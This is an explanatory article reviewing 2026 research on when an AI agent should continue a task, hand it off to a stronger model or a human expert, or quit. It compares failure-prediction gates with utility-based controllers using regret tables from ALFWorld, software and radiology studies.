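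An ordinary log shows only what followed from the option that someone chose. To find out what the others would have led to, Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks that a program can restart and replay:

1. An agent attempts a task, and the program records every step.
2. The program restarts the task and repeats the recorded actions up to a chosen point, checking that each step matches the original.
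3. From there, one copy of the run lets the agent continue to the end. Another gives control to the expert, a planner built into the simulation. Quitting is worth 0.
4. The program records the utility of each option, using the same prices as in the example above.

They then trained simple statistical models to predict these results from 26 features of the run so far, such as the number of steps taken, the type of the last action and the agent's stated confidence. A trained controller uses only these features, so it does not have to try out the options during a real task.

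The most informative comparison changed only what the model learned to predict, keeping the features, model type and decision rule the same. The rule divided the predicted values into three ranges, one for each option. Regret is the average utility lost by not choosing the option that turned out best. The second column of results comes from separate runs, with decision points spread across each task.

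| What the model predicts | Regret, main tests | Regret, spread-out points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert will succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of handing off | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both utilities, compared directly | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Predicting the utility of a handoff instead of predicting failure cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. At the spread-out points, the failure score did worse than always handing off, which had a regret of 0.263.

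Badly chosen thresholds caused part of the failure score's poor result in the main tests. Each run had only 4 to 20 examples for choosing them, and choosing them with hindsight lowered a similar failure gate's regret to 0.275. But the same shortage affected every row of the table, and the difference was still large in the spread-out tests, which had about 60 examples per run for choosing thresholds.

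### Why the difference alone is not enough

Predicting the utility of a handoff worked better than predicting its advantage, even though the advantage also takes account of the agent, because the agent could quit. Suppose the agent has a 10 per cent chance of success and the expert has a 40 per cent chance. With the payoffs used earlier, continuing is worth −0.90 and handing off −0.35, so the advantage is 0.55, but quitting is better than either. If the chances are instead 60 and 90 per cent, continuing is worth 0.10 and handing off 0.65. The advantage is still 0.55, but now the agent should hand off.

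The utility of a handoff is negative in the first case and positive in the second, so it distinguishes them. It can't show when a capable agent should carry on alone, but if the expert is reliable, an unnecessary handoff does little harm beyond the 0.05 penalty for handing off. A low value also usually meant that the agent was failing, because the agent could rarely complete a task that the planner could not.

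This shortcut depends on a good expert. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with weaker versions of the planner. In some, each of the planner's steps had a 10, 25 or 40 per cent chance of being replaced by a random command. In others, the run ended after the planner had taken only two or three steps.

| Expert | Predict failure | Predict handoff utility | Predict both utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
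| 10% random steps | 0.609 | 0.124 | 0.099 |
| 25% random steps | 0.605 | 0.058 | 0.099 |
| 40% random steps | 0.597 | 0.350 | 0.126 |
| Stops after two steps | 0.232 | 0.316 | 0.106 |
| Stops after three steps | 0.347 | 0.434 | 0.214 |

When the expert stopped early, the utility of a handoff was a worse guide than the failure score. An expert limited to two steps often fails at tasks the agent could have finished, so a low handoff utility no longer means the agent should quit. Predicting both utilities still helped. Each row comes from only six runs, so the figures are rough, but a designer who doesn't know how good the expert is should predict both.

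### A test with a real handoff

The planner is an unusually reliable expert. A more realistic test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, as the expert. The controller decided after every step whether to hand off, and once it handed off, GPT-5.4 finished the task.

| Policy | Handed off (%) | Succeeded (%) | Quit (%) | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always continues | 0 | 24 | 0 | −0.719 |
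| Always hand off | 100 | 40 | 0 | −0.391 |
| Failure score | 48 | 37 | 27 | −0.146 |
| Trained on each option's results | 35 | 45 | 28 | 0.020 |
| Quit after one step | 0 | 0 | 100 | −0.010 |

The controller that had learned from the results of each option succeeded more often than the failure gate and handed off less often. It also completed 15 more tasks than a policy of always handing off, so handing off later or not at all was better on at least 15 tasks.

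The result looks less impressive next to the last row. The penalty for failure is as large as the reward for success, so an agent that gives up after one step does almost as well as the best controller. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from quitting at better moments. The two controllers also differed in more than their training target, so this test isolates the target's effect less well than the earlier comparison.

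The agents that needed help were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger agent would fail less often and in different ways, so the gain could be much larger or smaller.

The gain also varied between tasks. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On two sets of reasoning questions, intervening only meant asking the same model to work out its answer again. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on school mathematics problems and from 0.436 to 0.417 on questions that combine several facts, though the second drop could be due to chance.

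To test whether the intervention was too weak, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second attempt with one that was always right. The controller's lead over the failure score rose from 0.028 to 0.127 in mathematics, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on the factual questions. However, when an intervention always works, the agent's true probability of failure is enough to decide when to intervene. The controller's lead in this test must therefore come from better estimates or better thresholds, and doesn't show that failure risk leaves out anything important.

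### When an accurate alarm does harm

A handoff can also ruin a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, count both effects. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

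p·r − (1−p)·d

which is positive only if p > d/(r+d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12 per cent and d about 56 per cent, so intervention could help only an agent that failed more than 82 per cent of the time. The agent failed 89 per cent of the time, and intervention did help a little. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

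On held-out runs, the alarm gave a failing run a higher score than a successful one about 94 per cent of the time. But when it triggered interventions on a set of factual questions, one model's success rate fell from 64 to 38 per cent, and another model lost between 0 and 4 percentage points. Even a perfect alarm, which intervened only in runs that would have failed, raised the success rate by just 4 to 8 points.

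Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to answer correctly. These interventions only undid the agent's last action or added a warning, and the same agent then continued. A capable expert who takes control should rescue more runs, so the figures for r and d don't apply to handoffs. The formula still applies, and a developer can estimate its terms with a small trial before turning on a gate.

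A failure alarm can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the current run, such as the difficulty of the problem or the ability of the model. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied seven recent models on 500 software problems. Predictors that read the first part of a run rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one 62 to 63 per cent of the time. A score that ignored the run and counted how many other models had failed the same problem did so 92 per cent of the time. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for problem difficulty and model ability, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions.

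Such an alarm mostly points to hard problems, where a second model may fail too. In this study, 45 per cent of failures were on problems that none of the seven models solved. Each model tried each problem only once, so some of these problems may have been solvable, but handing them to another of the seven would often not have helped. Shi and Assunção recommend stopping or asking a person when the problem is too hard, switching models when the agent is too weak, and retrying when a capable agent has had a bad run.

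How a system responds to a predicted failure matters as much as the prediction. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that stopping runs that seemed likely to fail and restarting from scratch raised the share of software problems solved only from 66.6 to 66.8 per cent. They point out that a failing run may still contain useful edits, and their own restart procedure raised the share to 71.8 per cent.

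### The cost of waiting

Waiting for clearer evidence before intervening can avoid disrupting good runs, but the agent may do something irreversible in the meantime. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person.

Suppose handing off now is worth 0.65. If the agent takes one more step first, the step has a 50% chance of going well, after which continuing is worth 0.90. If a bad step only opens the wrong file, the expert can still take over for 0.65, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.775. If a bad step sends an email and ruins the task, the agent can only quit, which is worth 0, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45. The agent should wait in the first case and hand off now in the second, even though the next step is equally likely to go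 wrong in both.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out a rule for when to stop and hand off. Let B be the probability that the agent's final answer will be right, q the same probability for the stronger model, L the cost of a wrong answer, γ the price of a handoff and κ the cost of each of the n remaining steps. Handing off has an expected cost of γ + (1−q)L, and finishing alone costs nκ + (1−B)L. Handing off is cheaper if

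B < q − γ/L + nκ/L

With q = 0.9, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.75 when no steps remain. The rule that gives this threshold compares handing off now with never handing off, so it ignores what the agent could learn by waiting. In Shaikh's simulation, an agent using this rule handed off 68 per cent of questions and got 93.4 per cent right. An agent using a rule that included the value of waiting handed off only 40 per cent and got 96.0 per cent right. The second rule's threshold stayed below 0.1 until the last step because the penalty for each extra step was only 0.002.

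Shaikh concludes that calibration matters more than the decision rule. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Shaikh's stronger model succeeds 90 per cent of the time no matter when it takes over, so the benefit of handing off always rises with the agent's risk of failure, and a well-calibrated score is enough. Lin and colleagues point out that, in general, a threshold on risk is optimal only under a condition of this kind. Shaikh accepts that a constant success rate is unrealistic. If an agent can damage the task before handing off, the expert's chance of success falls over time, and delay does more harm than it does in the simulation.

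Simple uncertainty gates can still work well when the larger model is a safe choice at almost any step. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) let a smaller model hand single actions to a larger one when it gave low probabilities to the words in its own chosen action. In ALFWorld, the smaller model, with 80 billion parameters, succeeded in 68.3 per cent of tasks alone, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in 78.3 per cent alone. Together they reached 80.8 per cent. Handing over about 15 per cent of decisions was enough to match the larger model. But handing over steps at random reached 77.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from having the larger model act some of the time. Choosing the uncertain steps added about 4 points.

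Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, address the timing of a permanent handoff without running the expert from every step. They run a cheap and a strong model once each from the start. When only the strong one succeeds, another model reads the cheap one's record and marks a range of steps where a handoff would probably still have helped. The resulting gate multiplies two estimates:

P(strong model can do the task) × P(time to hand off, given the warning signs so far)

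Signs that the cheap model is struggling include repeated actions and stalled progress. The gate multiplies an estimate of the strong model's chance of success by an estimate of how badly the cheap model is doing. The product stays low when the strong model is unlikely to succeed, so the gate partly accounts for whether a handoff would help. With this gate, the agent solved 159 of 274 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 137 when it handed off at a fixed step at a similar cost. However, the first estimate is of the strong model's chance from the start of the task, which can be quite different from its chance halfway through.

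### What the expert inherits

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model start on each of 500 software problems and then gave control to a stronger model from the same family. Claude Haiku 4.5 handed over to Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna handed over to GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how much of the stronger model's lead in success rate each kind of handoff recovered.

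| What the stronger model receives | Claude pair (%) | GPT pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files and the full record of the run | 47 | 36 |
| Edited files and a summary by the weaker model | 60 | 40 |
| Edited files only | 64 | 84 |

The full record seems to have led the stronger model into the weaker one's mistakes. For the Claude pair, a handoff with the full record cost $1.61 per task and solved 69.2 per cent of the problems. Discarding the work and restarting with the stronger model cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and by Ganz and colleagues' estimate would have solved 79.2 per cent. A gate for software agents should therefore estimate the value of the actual handoff, taking into account what the expert will read, and should treat a fresh start as a separate option. A fresh start is possible only if the agent can undo any changes it has made outside the task.

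When the expert is a person, the decision to hand off also depends on who else is waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a queue of questions for human experts, in which every waiting question adds a penalty in each round. In the earlier example with an advantage of 0.55, the agent should hand off if the expert is free. If joining the queue adds 0.60 in delay penalties, the agent should continue alone, even though its own chance of success and the expert's are unchanged.

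A person may also give advice without taking control, and the advice is then useful only if it could change what happens next. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) tested this in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, with an image classifier and five radiologists reading chest X-rays. If patients are treated only when the probability of disease is above 5/6, a radiologist's reading that raises it from 30 to 70 per cent is informative, but the patient still goes untreated. Among the tenth of cases in which the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision in 11.2 per cent of cases with a threshold of one half, and in 97.4 per cent with a threshold of 5/6.
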